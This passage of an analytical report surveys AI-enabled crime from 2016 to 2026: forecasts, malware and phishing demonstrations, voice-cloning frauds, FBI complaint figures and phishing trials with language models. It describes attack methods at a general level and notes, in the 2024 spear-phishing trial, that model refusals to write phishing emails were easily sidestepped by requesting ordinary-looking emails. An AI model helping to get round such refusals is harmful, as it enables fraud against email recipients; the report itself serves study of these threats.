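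In the summary of its 2018 talk *DeepLocker*, IBM Research wrote that cybercriminals "increasingly weaponize AI". But IBM said in a blog post that nobody had yet seen malware like DeepLocker in a real attack. It expected the appearance of such malware to be "only a matter of time" because the AI tools and the malware techniques were both publicly available.

### The forecast of February 2018

Six months before DeepLocker, 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and companies published the best-known forecast of AI crime. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and covered technologies that already existed, at least as early demonstrations, or were plausible within five years.

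Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make attacks cheaper. Once trained, an AI system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and copies of it can do the task many more times. AI software also spreads easily, because researchers publish their methods and others often reproduce them within days or weeks. More people should therefore be able to carry out a given attack, more often and against more targets. Attackers have had to choose between sending many generic messages and a few tailored ones. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make that choice less necessary, so that attacks would become both more numerous and more precisely aimed.

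For digital security, they expected AI to expand labour-intensive attacks, with spear phishing as their main example. They also expected new kinds of attack that imitate people's voices, find software flaws automatically or exploit weaknesses in AI systems. Their scenarios included chatbots that win a victim's trust in long conversations, software that negotiates with ransomware victims, and programs that pick out the people most able and willing to pay. They predicted that attackers would submit many versions of a malicious file to VirusTotal and use AI to learn which ones escaped detection, much as Anderson and colleagues had suggested.

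The forecast's main evidence about phishing was SNAP_R. On malware, it relied on the reinforcement-learning work and two related demonstrations, one that invented web domains for malware to contact and one that disguised malicious PDF files. Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar co-wrote both the forecast and the reinforcement-learning paper, but the forecast describes that experiment in one sentence and doesn't mention how well random edits had done. It does report that the winner of a 2016 hacking contest between automated systems, run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, fared poorly against human experts.

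*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* used its five-year limit to decide which technologies to consider. It did not predict that criminals would adopt all of them by February 2023, and it said that its scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might never happen. Most of its expectations also depended on defences failing to keep up. It gave no probabilities, and for criminals copying the specific demonstrations it gave no date beyond "in the future". In one fictional scenario, organised criminals adopt AI tools for finding software flaws "after a year or two".

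In a survey at an earlier Black Hat conference, cited by Brundage and colleagues, 62% of the attendees who responded thought that somebody would use AI in an attack within 12 months. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack based on AI, although they allowed that some might be hard to recognise. The police in Shaoxing had announced their possible AI CAPTCHA case five months before their report, which shows how easily researchers can overlook a case reported in another country and language.

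The forecast also mentions Russian hackers who sent tailored messages containing malware to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department. The campaign resembled SNAP_R, but the hackers were probably working for a state, and Brundage and colleagues had no evidence that the hackers had automated the writing. If people wrote the messages, the case shows that a well-staffed organisation could run such a campaign without automated writing.

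### Three assessments from 2020

Two years later, researchers at University College London asked experts from universities, government, the police and business to rank possible AI crimes over the following 15 years. According to Verdict, the ranking was based on each crime's harm, the criminal's profit, how easy the crime would be and how hard it would be to prevent. Deepfakes came first, and tailored phishing was also among the crimes of high concern. Such a ranking helps the police set priorities, but it contains no date or number that anyone could check in 2022.

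Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol published their report on 19 November 2020 (UNICRI, 2020). In it, they surveyed current practice and made predictions. They described AI malware as still in its infancy and most known attacks as theoretical, but in the same passage they called the techniques that researchers had studied "proof that criminals are already taking steps" to use more AI. Work by security researchers cannot prove anything about what criminals are doing.

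Their predictions gave a large role to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in June 2020. They expected criminals to use such models to write good phishing messages in less common languages, imitate a chief executive's style in an email requesting money, and produce computer code without knowing how to program. They also imagined a scammer who automates the first three emails of a fraud and takes over only when a victim looks likely to pay. This would save labour at the stage where most potential victims drop out, a benefit the 2018 forecast had described less specifically.

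Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), were more sceptical. In *Automating Cyber Attacks*, they asked what machine learning would add to the automation that hackers already had. Two of the existing tools, Metasploit and AutoSploit, don't need machine learning. Metasploit is free and has thousands of ready-made attacks, which it can match to the weaknesses of a particular computer. AutoSploit combines Metasploit with a search engine for vulnerable machines, so an attacker can find and attack targets with very little work.

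Buchanan and colleagues saw no obvious reason for most attackers to adopt machine learning, because it needs suitable data and is complicated to deploy, and existing tools already met many attackers' goals. They made an exception for spear phishing, which was still largely manual, and thought machine learning could soon increase both its scale and its success rate. They expected reinforcement learning to matter most in the longer run, though they called this speculative. They also said their general conclusion could change if existing automation became less effective or machine learning became easier to use.

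This disagreement with the 2018 forecast is mostly about incentives, since both groups thought the attacks were technically possible. Brundage and colleagues reasoned from how AI would lower the cost of attacks, while Buchanan and colleagues compared AI with the cheap methods attackers already had. The experiments give some support to Buchanan and colleagues' approach, because copied tweets and random edits had worked about as well per attempt as the machine-learning versions.

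### What the record showed by the end of 2022

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol searched VirusTotal for malicious files containing traces of the machine-learning toolkits TensorFlow, PyTorch and RapidMiner. To avoid false alarms, they counted a file only if at least two antivirus products flagged it as malicious. The first searches returned several files, but all were false positives, and the refined searches found nothing.

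They then looked for malware that used AI over the internet. They searched Trend Micro's records of the connections malware makes, both in its laboratory and on customers' computers, for the web addresses of AI services rented out by companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Again they found no examples. They suggested that such services might be too expensive for criminals or make them easier to catch.

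The three organisations acknowledged that they could not prove that no malware used machine learning. The searches could also find AI only if it was inside the malware or if the malware contacted it. MalGAN and the reinforcement-learning system run on the attacker's own computer, and the victim receives an ordinary-looking file. SNAP_R leaves only a tweet, and DeepPhish only a web address. The searches had a reasonable chance of finding only one of the five techniques, DeepLocker, and a careful author could have hidden the traces of the toolkit.

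Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol found that the number of discussions about AI on criminal forums was "not significant yet". Someone on the forum Torum asked for help with DeepExploit, a publicly available program that uses reinforcement learning to choose attacks. Another forum post listed an AI password-guessing tool among other free hacking software. That post shows only that somebody had recommended the tool, though the three organisations treated it as a sign that criminals were already using such tools.

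The forums did have some AI products for sale. XEvil, which its sellers said used neural networks to solve CAPTCHAs, rented for 10,000 rubles (about $136) a month. Another seller offered software that imitated human listeners on Spotify to earn royalties from fake plays. Both products automated repetitive tasks that criminals were already doing in large numbers, and both had to get past a website's checks for bots.

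There is no confirmed case on record of criminals using any of the five demonstrated techniques before the end of 2022. The table shows how long each technique had been public by then.

| Technique | First shown | What an investigator would find afterwards | Time without a confirmed criminal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP_R | August 2016 | A short post with a link | Over 6 years 4 months |
| MalGAN | February 2017 | A program with functions it does not need | Over 5 years 10 months |
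| Reinforcement-learning evasion | 2017 | A slightly altered program | At least 5 years |
| DeepLocker | August 2018 | A program with a neural network inside | Over 4 years 4 months |
| DeepPhish | 2018 | An unusual web address | At least 4 years |

These waiting times are censored, like the unfinished row in the forged-cheque example, and they are better evidence about routine use than about first use. A single fraudster could have run SNAP_R's code in 2017 without anyone knowing. If thousands had, some would probably have asked for help, sold improved versions or left a copy on a computer that the police later seized. The near-silence on the forums in 2020 makes widespread use before then unlikely, even for techniques that leave no trace in the attack itself.

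The evidence for 2021 and 2022 is weaker because the searches had ended, so the only evidence is the lack of a confirmed case. UNICRI's *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence* (May 2026) also suggests that the change came later. It dated AI's effect on the nature and scale of cybercrime to "the last two years", which would place the change in about 2024.

Criminals ignored SNAP_R even though almost any fraudster could afford its $86 of computing. A buyer would also have had to collect training data, build believable Twitter accounts and replace them whenever Twitter closed them. Pasting the same message by hand got a similar share of people to click and required no machine learning. Buchanan and colleagues had said that their doubts would weaken if machine learning became easier to use, and in November 2022 the release of ChatGPT let anyone ask for a persuasive email without training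 a model.

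## Voice cloning, from the first demonstrations in 2016 to fraud complaints in 2026

Voice cloning means making a computer speak new sentences in a particular person's voice. Free software for it was available more than three years before ChatGPT. A fraudster can use it to pose as a company director who needs an urgent payment, or as a grandchild who needs bail money. Fraudsters had long done both in their own voices, by telling a plausible story and rushing the victim. A cloned voice helps them only if it persuades people who would not have believed an ordinary impostor.

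### From twenty minutes of speech to five seconds

Adobe demonstrated a program called VoCo at a conference in San Diego in early November 2016 (Klier, 2016, *Adobe Showcases Speech Synthesis App VoCo*). An editor could type words that a speaker had never said and hear them in that speaker's voice. VoCo needed about 20 minutes of recorded speech from the speaker. It divided the recording into tiny pieces of sound, chose the pieces that matched the new words, and joined them as smoothly as possible.

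VoCo's developer, Zeyu Jin, says in fxguide's *What sorcery is this?* that the version demonstrated was "not based on deep learning". fxguide still counts it as AI in the broad sense, so the start of the lag between demonstration and criminal adoption depends on how AI is defined, as it does for the early CAPTCHA solvers.

The Montreal start-up Lyrebird reduced the recorded speech needed to clone a voice to one minute. The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone's voice* (2017) covered the announcement on 24 April. Lyrebird released sample clips with the announcement and planned to sell access to developers. Its neural networks first learned from hours of speech by many people, and could then pick up a new voice quickly because voices have so much in common.

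In Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, the speech researcher Timo Baumann pointed out that the clips had a buzzing noise, a faintly robotic sound and no breathing. He thought convincing real-time copies were still a few years away.

In June 2018, a team at Google needed only about five seconds of speech. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, describe a system made of three neural networks:

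- The speaker encoder converts a short recording into 256 numbers that describe the voice. It learned to do this by practising telling 18,000 speakers apart.
- The synthesizer combines those numbers with a written text and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch should be at each moment.
- The vocoder turns the chart into sound.

Only the encoder needs a recording of the person to be copied. The recording needs no transcript, and copying a new voice requires no retraining. The amount of speech needed could fall so far because the system has already learned from other people's speech how speech works, and uses the recording only to identify how one voice differs.

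The Google team asked people to rate the similarity of two voices from 1 to 5. A clone and a real recording of the same person scored 3.28. Two real recordings of one person scored 4.67, and recordings of two people of the same sex scored 2.25. By this measure, the clone was less than halfway from a stranger's voice to the speaker's own. Jia and colleagues concluded that the clone was not good enough to be "confusable with a real speaker" and listed the inability to copy accents as a limitation.

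Google did not release its program, but Corentin Jemine, a master's student at the University of Liège, rebuilt it and published the code. Jemine (2019), in *Real-Time Voice Cloning*, calls this the first public version, and it also ran in real time. Synced (2019) wrote that anyone could now clone a voice from five seconds of audio. The software directory Ecosyste.ms dates the project's web page to 26 May 2019 and counts 52,392 users who had bookmarked it by October 2024. This count does not measure fraud, and many of these users were presumably students and hobbyists.

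### Can people hear the difference?

By 2025 researchers were testing clones from ElevenLabs, a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used it to clone the voices of 220 people for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said the speaker was the same about 80% of the time. They rarely mistook two real people with similar voices for one person, so they were not answering "same" to everything.

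Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They did slightly better than chance. The table compares them with listeners in three similar tests, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Test | Listeners | Fake voices identified correctly | Real voices identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller's 2021 test | 472 | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Barrington and colleagues, 2025 | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% |
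| Lavan and colleagues, 2025 | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |

The result in the third row comes from *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), in which listeners could not tell clones from real speakers at all. The clones had advantages that a fraudster's clones may lack. Each was based on about four minutes of clean speech, and the researchers replaced clips that had obvious faults. They also removed breaths and background noise from every recording, including the real ones, which took away some of the signs of a human speaker.

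Listeners detected nearly as large a share of fakes in 2026 (last row) as in 2021 (first row), but the 2026 figure covers 138 voice systems, including many older ones. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) also reports that listeners identified only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services. That figure is close to Barrington's result and more relevant to crime, because anyone can buy these services. Judgments of real voices changed more. Listeners took 36% of them for fakes, up from 27% five years earlier.

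All these listeners knew that some of the voices were fake, while a fraud victim usually has no such warning. But a victim may know the real person well, whereas the listeners were judging strangers. Barrington's test of pairs is closer to a real call because nobody had mentioned AI, though a telephone line, background noise and panic could all change the result.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) did use the language of scam calls. AI voices and paid human speakers read the same scripts about bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes, and 22 participants judged whether each voice was AI or human. They were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. However, the experiment used only two AI voices and two human ones, and most participants took most of the human recordings for AI. The low score may therefore reflect those four voices more than scam calls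 in general. The AI voices were also stock voices, not copies of anyone the participants might trust.

Someone who mistakes a fake voice for a real one also won't necessarily pay a scammer. Bhatti and colleagues mention a separate system, ViKing, that phones people and conducts the whole conversation. In controlled experiments, it got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates. Those experiments are closer to fraud than a listening test is, although ViKing's success does not depend on copying a particular person.

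### Can machines hear the difference?

Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice. Their software compares the caller's voice with a stored recording and accepts the call if the two are similar enough. A voice clone is designed to sound like the customer, so these systems are an obvious target.

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs. The voice-recognition system accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the clones, depending on the program, although it was set to accept an ordinary stranger only once in 10,000 attempts. According to the method section, the researchers had trained this system themselves, though the paper's summary calls the systems commercial. They also used 20 minutes of speech from each person, far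 more than a fraudster could get from a voicemail greeting.

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) provides better evidence about real banks. It reports that independent security testers got past banks' working systems with accessible cloning tools. The testers had permission, so these are still demonstrations. A criminal may also find it easier to avoid the voice check, because when a system fails to recognise a genuine customer, the bank usually falls back on a PIN, security questions or a conversation with staff, all of which fraudsters have years of practice with.

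Software that looks for signs of artificial speech has a different weakness, which is that it can be much less accurate on speech systems newer than those it trained on. Hong's detector had an error rate of 0.83% on clones from the programs it had trained on, but 24.84% on eight newer systems. Unlike with CAPTCHAs, the defender has to keep up with the attacker's new tools.

### The €220,000 call

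In March 2019, the chief executive of a British energy company took a phone call that seemed to come from the head of its German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) made this the best-known early example of voice-cloning fraud.

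The fraudsters phoned twice more, first to say that the parent company had already paid the money back, and later that day to ask for a second payment. By then the executive had noticed that no refund had arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number, and he refused. The first payment had already moved from Hungary to Mexico and other places.

The account comes from Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at Euler Hermes, the insurer that covered the whole loss. Kirsch said the executive had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. He also copied his own voice with a commercial product and found the result realistic. This test showed only that fraudsters could have cloned the boss's voice.

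The Wall Street Journal mentions no recording of the calls and no forensic analysis, and nobody appears to have published either since. The police had ended their investigation, investigators had identified no suspects, and Europol had not taken part. The executive had an understandable reason to remember the voice as perfect, and an insurer that covers fraud can gain from publicity about a new kind of fraud. Sophos' *Scammers deepfake CEO's voice to talk underling into $243,000 transfer* repeats the story with the caveat "if this turns out to indeed be a deepfake audio scam".

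Cloning was possible with the available technology, but not certain. Jemine's free program appeared two months too late. Google's system was not public and could not copy accents, the feature that convinced the executive. The fraudster could have bought a commercial service, as Kirsch believed, or spliced real recordings, but would also have had to answer the executive's questions without suspicious pauses. Someone good at accents could have done this without software.

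The first credible report of criminal voice cloning dates from March 2019, which is enough to count as first documented use as defined here. That was a little over two years after VoCo and nine months after Google's paper. If the caller was a human mimic, the true date is later.

### Two larger frauds and a political robocall

In January 2020, a company's branch manager took a call from someone who sounded like a director of the parent company and said the company was about to make an acquisition. Emails that seemed to come from the director and a lawyer supported the story, and the manager transferred about $35 million. Forbes reported the case in October 2021, citing a US court filing in which investigators in the United Arab Emirates asked for help tracing some of the money. The investigators believed the fraudsters had cloned the director's voice.

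A request from investigators is stronger evidence than an insurer's account, because it is part of a criminal inquiry and they had to justify it to a court. But Forbes described no recording or technical test that would confirm the cloning. It is also unclear how much the voice contributed, because the manager had also received false emails about a secret acquisition, a standard way of defrauding companies.

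The fraud against Arup, a British engineering company, used video too. In January 2024, an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a confidential transaction and at first suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the company's finance chief and other colleagues, and afterwards sent about $25 million to the fraudsters. Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake. They believed the fraudsters had prepared the video beforehand from public recordings, so they would not have had to imitate several people live.

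Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. The victim and the police describe the same method, which makes the evidence much stronger than it was in 2019, even though the public has not seen the call. The account is still partly a reconstruction, and a company may find it less embarrassing to have lost money to an elaborate deepfake than to an ordinary trick.

The clearest evidence that someone cloned a voice to deceive people by phone comes from a case with no theft. Also in January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a recorded call in which President Biden seemed to tell them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. Barrington and colleagues name Steven Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the recording, and the man who made it with ElevenLabs for $150. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million, but a jury later acquitted him of the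 criminal charges. The recording, the software, the maker and the price are all publicly known, which is not true of any of the three frauds.

### The FBI's count

Three large cases in five years cannot show how common the technique is. The FBI published its first figures on AI in April 2026, in its report on 2025 complaints. It counted 22,364 AI-related complaints (2.2% of the 1,008,597 total), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the $20.877 billion total). The table gives the same shares for the types of fraud in which impersonation matters most. One of these is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money, as in the three frauds above.

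| Type of complaint | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints of this type | AI-related losses | Share of losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
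| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of AI-related losses. The FBI describes criminals using chatbots to hold thousands of conversations at once, and fake videos of celebrities recommending an investment. Voices are one part of this, but the report does not separate them from text, images and video.

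Business email compromise is the category closest to the 2019 call. Companies reported $3.046 billion in losses from it, of which $30.3 million, or about 1%, came from complaints that mentioned AI. That $30.3 million includes losses from emails written by chatbots. It is only a little more than Arup lost in a single fraud, so one large case could almost double the figure in a future year.

The closest figure for voice cloning is for "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these scams in 2025, about 0.6% of the AI-related losses and 0.02% of all losses. A caller can also carry out this scam without voice cloning, by sobbing over a bad connection, and victims can't reliably tell the difference.

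### How far to trust the count

The AI label means only that a complaint mentions AI, so it depends on what victims say. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the report describes no test of recordings or messages. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) presents the $893 million as money lost to AI-related scams, but the label can't establish that those scams used AI.

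The FBI stresses that victims may miss AI, and listeners in tests did fail to recognise between 27% and 58% of fake voices. But the tests also suggest that people may suspect AI when the caller is human. Suppose 1,000 people receive scam calls, 100 from cloned voices and 900 from human callers. If they judged as well as the listeners in Müller and Choong's test, they would correctly recognise 71 clones and wrongly suspect AI in 323 of the human calls. They would therefore report 394 AI calls, almost four times the true number.

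Real victims would report far fewer, because nobody asks them to judge every voice. Still, the example shows that victims' reports don't necessarily undercount clones. When few calls use clones, false reports can outnumber missed clones even if people mistake only a modest share of human callers for clones. Publicity about voice cloning could increase false reports by giving victims an explanation for having believed a stranger.

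People aged 60 and over made 20% of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-related ones. They may be less likely to notice AI, but laboratory results on age conflict. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which older people were easier to fool, whereas Barrington's team tested listeners up to the age of 77 and found no significant effect of age. Criminals may also use AI less often in frauds aimed at older people, or older victims may be less likely to think of AI when they write a complaint.

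The AI-related complaints that the FBI lists by type of crime add up to 13,496, which is 8,868 fewer than its total for AI-related complaints. The FBI's table for all complaints also falls short of its total, by about 240,000, so many complaints may have no listed type. If the FBI classified them, the percentages for individual frauds could change.

Surveys suggest that AI voice scams are far more common than complaints indicate. The security company McAfee surveyed about 7,000 people in the United States and six other countries in 2023, and one in ten said they had personally encountered such a scam. Müller and Choong cite McAfee's study when they describe these scams as widespread. One in ten American adults would be more than 25 million people, over a thousand times the number of AI-related complaints of every kind that the FBI received in 2025. Part of the difference arises because most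 people who get a suspicious call lose nothing and never report it. But respondents could not check whether a voice was artificial, and McAfee sells protection against scams.

Phone fraud was growing quickly before voice-cloning tools became available. Pindrop, a voice-security company, reported that the rate of voice fraud rose by more than 350% between 2013 and 2017, according to Sophos. Pindrop counted new voice technology among the causes, but cloning can hardly explain most of the rise, because Lyrebird announced its product only in April 2017 and Jemine's free version came two years later.

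## Phishing by language models, 2021 to 2026

Email fraud depends on believable messages, which language models can write on request. SNAP_R had needed days of training to produce short tweets. With GPT-3, developers approved by OpenAI could get a complete email from a plain instruction in under a minute. Researchers and security companies have since sent AI-written phishing emails to many thousands of people to see how many would click. Others have tried to measure how much of the phishing in real inboxes is AI-written.

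### GPT-3 in Singapore, 2021

*Turing in a Box* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes an early trial by four security specialists from Singapore's government technology agency. They gave a target's LinkedIn profile, tweets and blog posts to Humantic AI, a commercial service that analyses personality for sales and recruitment staff. It returned advice such as to be formal and objective. The team added this advice to GPT-3's prompt, and GPT-3 wrote the email.

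The drafts were impressive but unreliable, so a person had to select and edit them. One draft, supposedly from a human resources department, cited Singapore's data-protection law and explained the benefits of filling in a form. But it set a deadline in 2018 and blanked out the sender's email address.

In three authorised exercises, the team sent AI-written emails to 25, 117 and 10 people, and emails from its usual manual process to the same number of people each time. The AI-written emails did better. The team then sent personalised AI emails to 17 people who had proved susceptible in the first round. It had no human-written spear phishing for comparison, because the manual process had done too poorly in that round. People who have clicked once are also likely to click again, so success with this group is weak evidence that personalisation helped.

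### Contests with professionals, 2023

In early 2023 Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees by sending them harmless phishing emails, gave the same prompt to ChatGPT and to its red team, professionals who attack organisations to test their defences. Among more than 53,000 email users in over 100 countries, 4.2% of recipients clicked on the red team's emails and 2.9% on ChatGPT's (Hoxhunt, 2023).

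In October 2023, IBM reported a similar contest at a healthcare company. ChatGPT produced an email about career advancement from five prompts in five minutes. IBM's specialists, who usually take about 16 hours, searched the company's blog, LinkedIn and the employer-review site Glassdoor, found a new wellness programme and the person who ran it, and wrote a short survey invitation. Each email went to more than 800 employees. Employees were less likely to report the human email as suspicious, and it won narrowly. *Human-Crafted Phishing Emails Only Three Percent More Successful Than AI-Generated Ones* (Sjouwerman, 2023) gives the margin as three percent.

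For a mass mailing, the time saved matters less than it seems. The five-minute figure excludes the experiments IBM needed to arrive at its five prompts. Also, 16 hours of work for 800 recipients is only 72 seconds each, and if a criminal sent the same email to 80,000 people, the writing time would be less than a second each.

### Fully automated spear phishing, 2024

AI saves much more time when every victim gets a different email. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that researched each target as well as writing the email. GPT-4o searched the web for the target, usually stopping after two to five sources, and wrote a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write the email. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of targets and described the wrong person for 4%. Most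 models refused to write a "phishing email", but this gave little protection because a good phishing email can look exactly like a legitimate one.

The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, and offered them a $5 gift card or donation. The participants stated their university and field, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of about 25:

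| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited to get past email filters | 12% |
| Written by a human expert | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

With groups this small, a measured 54% is consistent with a true rate between about 35% and 71%, so the AI could have been clearly better or clearly worse than the expert. Its lead over the edited spam is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

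The human expert sent everyone in the group the same email, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects. The AI wrote a separate email for each person but got no more clicks. Similarly, SNAP_R's tailored tweets had no clear advantage over copied ones. Heiding and colleagues doubt that a single email would work as well on a larger and more varied group. Researching and writing to each person by hand took them about 34 minutes, while the tool did it for about four cents.

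The trial does show progress in automation. A year earlier, studies including *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) had found that AI needed human help to match experts. In the 2024 trial, the researchers changed the wording of about half the emails in the corrected group, usually by only a word or two, and the changes brought no measurable benefit.

### Hoxhunt's later rounds

Hoxhunt repeated its comparison in November 2024 and March 2025, replacing the single ChatGPT prompt with an AI agent. The agent had details such as each user's job and country, and Hoxhunt kept refining its model and prompts. Each round consisted of 70,000 emails. According to Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025), AI had overtaken the human red team, and its performance relative to the team had improved by 55% since 2023.

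Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) examined the underlying click rates. The AI's rate was 2.9% in 2023 and 2.78% in 2025, while the human red team's fell from 4.2% to 2.25%. Most of the AI's 55% gain relative to the red team therefore comes from the decline in the red team's rate. Hoxhunt warns that its method changed after 2023, so the two later rounds make a fairer comparison. Between those rounds, the AI's rate rose from 2.1% to 2.78% and the red team's hardly changed.

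The AI's final lead was about five extra clicks per 1,000 emails. One of the agent's two tasks was to improve attacks that people had written, so some of its emails were partly human work. Hoxhunt sells the agent as a training product.

### Why the click rates differ so much

Heiding's AI emails got almost 20 times the click rate of Hoxhunt's, but the recipients were too different for this to mean that his AI was 20 times as persuasive. Heiding's participants had volunteered for a study, named their interests and then received an offer that matched them, so clicking was fairly reasonable. Hoxhunt's recipients were employees whose companies were training them to spot phishing. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) cites another trial, in which AI-written phishing deceived 11% of older volunteers.

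The percentages also depend on who counts as a recipient. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails in batches of ten to avoid spam filters, and reworked the ordinary spam until email programs accepted it. A criminal who mails in bulk loses many messages before anyone can read them. However, 41 of the study's 101 participants showed no sign of activity within a week, so the click rate among people who read the email may have been higher than 54%.

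High rates also predate GPT-3. In a 2019 study cited by Lim and colleagues, 43% of users fell for simulated spear phishing. A click rate is therefore useful mainly for comparing emails within one trial. Even then, the emails may differ in more than their author. IBM's specialists, for example, researched the company, while ChatGPT wrote for the healthcare industry in general.

Click rates are much lower in real inboxes. According to TechRadar's *European cyber threats are growing much faster than other regions* (November 2026), the security company Proofpoint counted 2.0 clicks worldwide for every 100 threat emails delivered, and 8.3 in Europe. If AI-written phishing got 54 clicks per 100 emails, as in Heiding's trial, it could make up at most 3.7% of the threat emails delivered worldwide, even if nobody clicked on any of the others. Emails like those in the trial must therefore be rare,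 or far less effective on people who did not sign up for a study.

### From a click to a loss

Like the SNAP_R experiment, these trials did not follow anyone as far as a loss of money, for ethical reasons. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) stopped even earlier, with volunteers rating how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails seemed, because sending attacks to their intended targets would have raised serious ethical concerns.

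Heiding and colleagues filled in the missing steps with assumptions. They found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a payment, so they borrowed the rate at which visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers, typically 2.35%. They took $136 as the proceeds of a successful attack. The expected income from one AI-written email is then:

0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.72

Heiding and colleagues estimated that about one recipient in 79 would pay. After subtracting five cents for the AI and the sending address, and valuing the criminal's time at an average Russian wage, they calculated a profit of about $95 an hour for the AI and a loss of $2 an hour for the human expert. They concluded that AI could make phishing large groups up to 50 times as profitable.

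That contrast depends on how they counted working time. They assigned the human expert 30 minutes for each recipient, although the expert in the trial sent one email to the whole group. If the 30 minutes are divided among 25 people, the same formula gives the expert a profit of about $81 an hour. The AI would keep a larger advantage where every victim needs a different email. But they also counted 15 minutes for each copy of ordinary spam, although real spammers send the same text to thousands of people. As a result, ordinary phishing loses money under every assumption in their calculation.

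### How much real phishing does AI write?

In October 2023, IBM had not seen criminals use generative AI on a wide scale in phishing campaigns. Later estimates vary greatly:

- Hoxhunt judged that AI wrote between 0.7% and 4.7% of the phishing emails that got past filters in 2024.
- The email-security company Mimecast put the share at 12% in 2025, according to Hoxhunt, which presumes that this figure covers emails that filters caught.
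- Researchers from Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that by April 2025 AI wrote about half of all spam, but only about 14% of business email compromise.
- Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches put the amount of AI-written text in malicious emails at about twice the level of two years earlier.

Some of the variation comes from counting different things. Spam includes a lot of unwanted advertising, whose senders have the same reasons to use a chatbot as other marketers. Business email compromise is often a short request for payment, which takes little effort to write. One AI-written template sent to a million people also counts as a million emails, even though a criminal used AI only once.

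The estimates also depend on software that guesses whether AI wrote a text. Many detectors look at how probable a language model finds each word, because people tend to choose unlikely words more often than AI does. In tests by Lim and colleagues, human writers used words outside the model's top 100 predictions 7.23 times as often as GPT-3 did, but only 2.88 times as often as a further-trained version of the older GPT-2. A detector can therefore work well on one model's writing and poorly on another's, and Lim and colleagues called the existing methods "brittle and model-dependent".

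A detector makes two kinds of error. It misses some AI-written emails and wrongly flags some human ones. The share it reports is:

reported share = (true share × detection rate) + (human share × false-alarm rate)

The table assumes a detector that recognises 90% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 3% of human ones.

| True AI-written share | Share the detector reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
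| 2% | 4.7% |
| 12% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 46.5% |

When AI-written emails are rare, false alarms can make up most of a detector's count, as with complaints about cloned voices. Hoxhunt gives no error rates alongside its range, but with this detector's error rates, its upper figure of 4.7% would mean a true share of only 2%. Mimecast's 12% would mean a true share of about 10%, or 2.5% if the false-alarm rate were 10% instead of 3%. When the true share is high, the detector's count is too low, because it misses more AI-written emails than it wrongly flags human-written ones.

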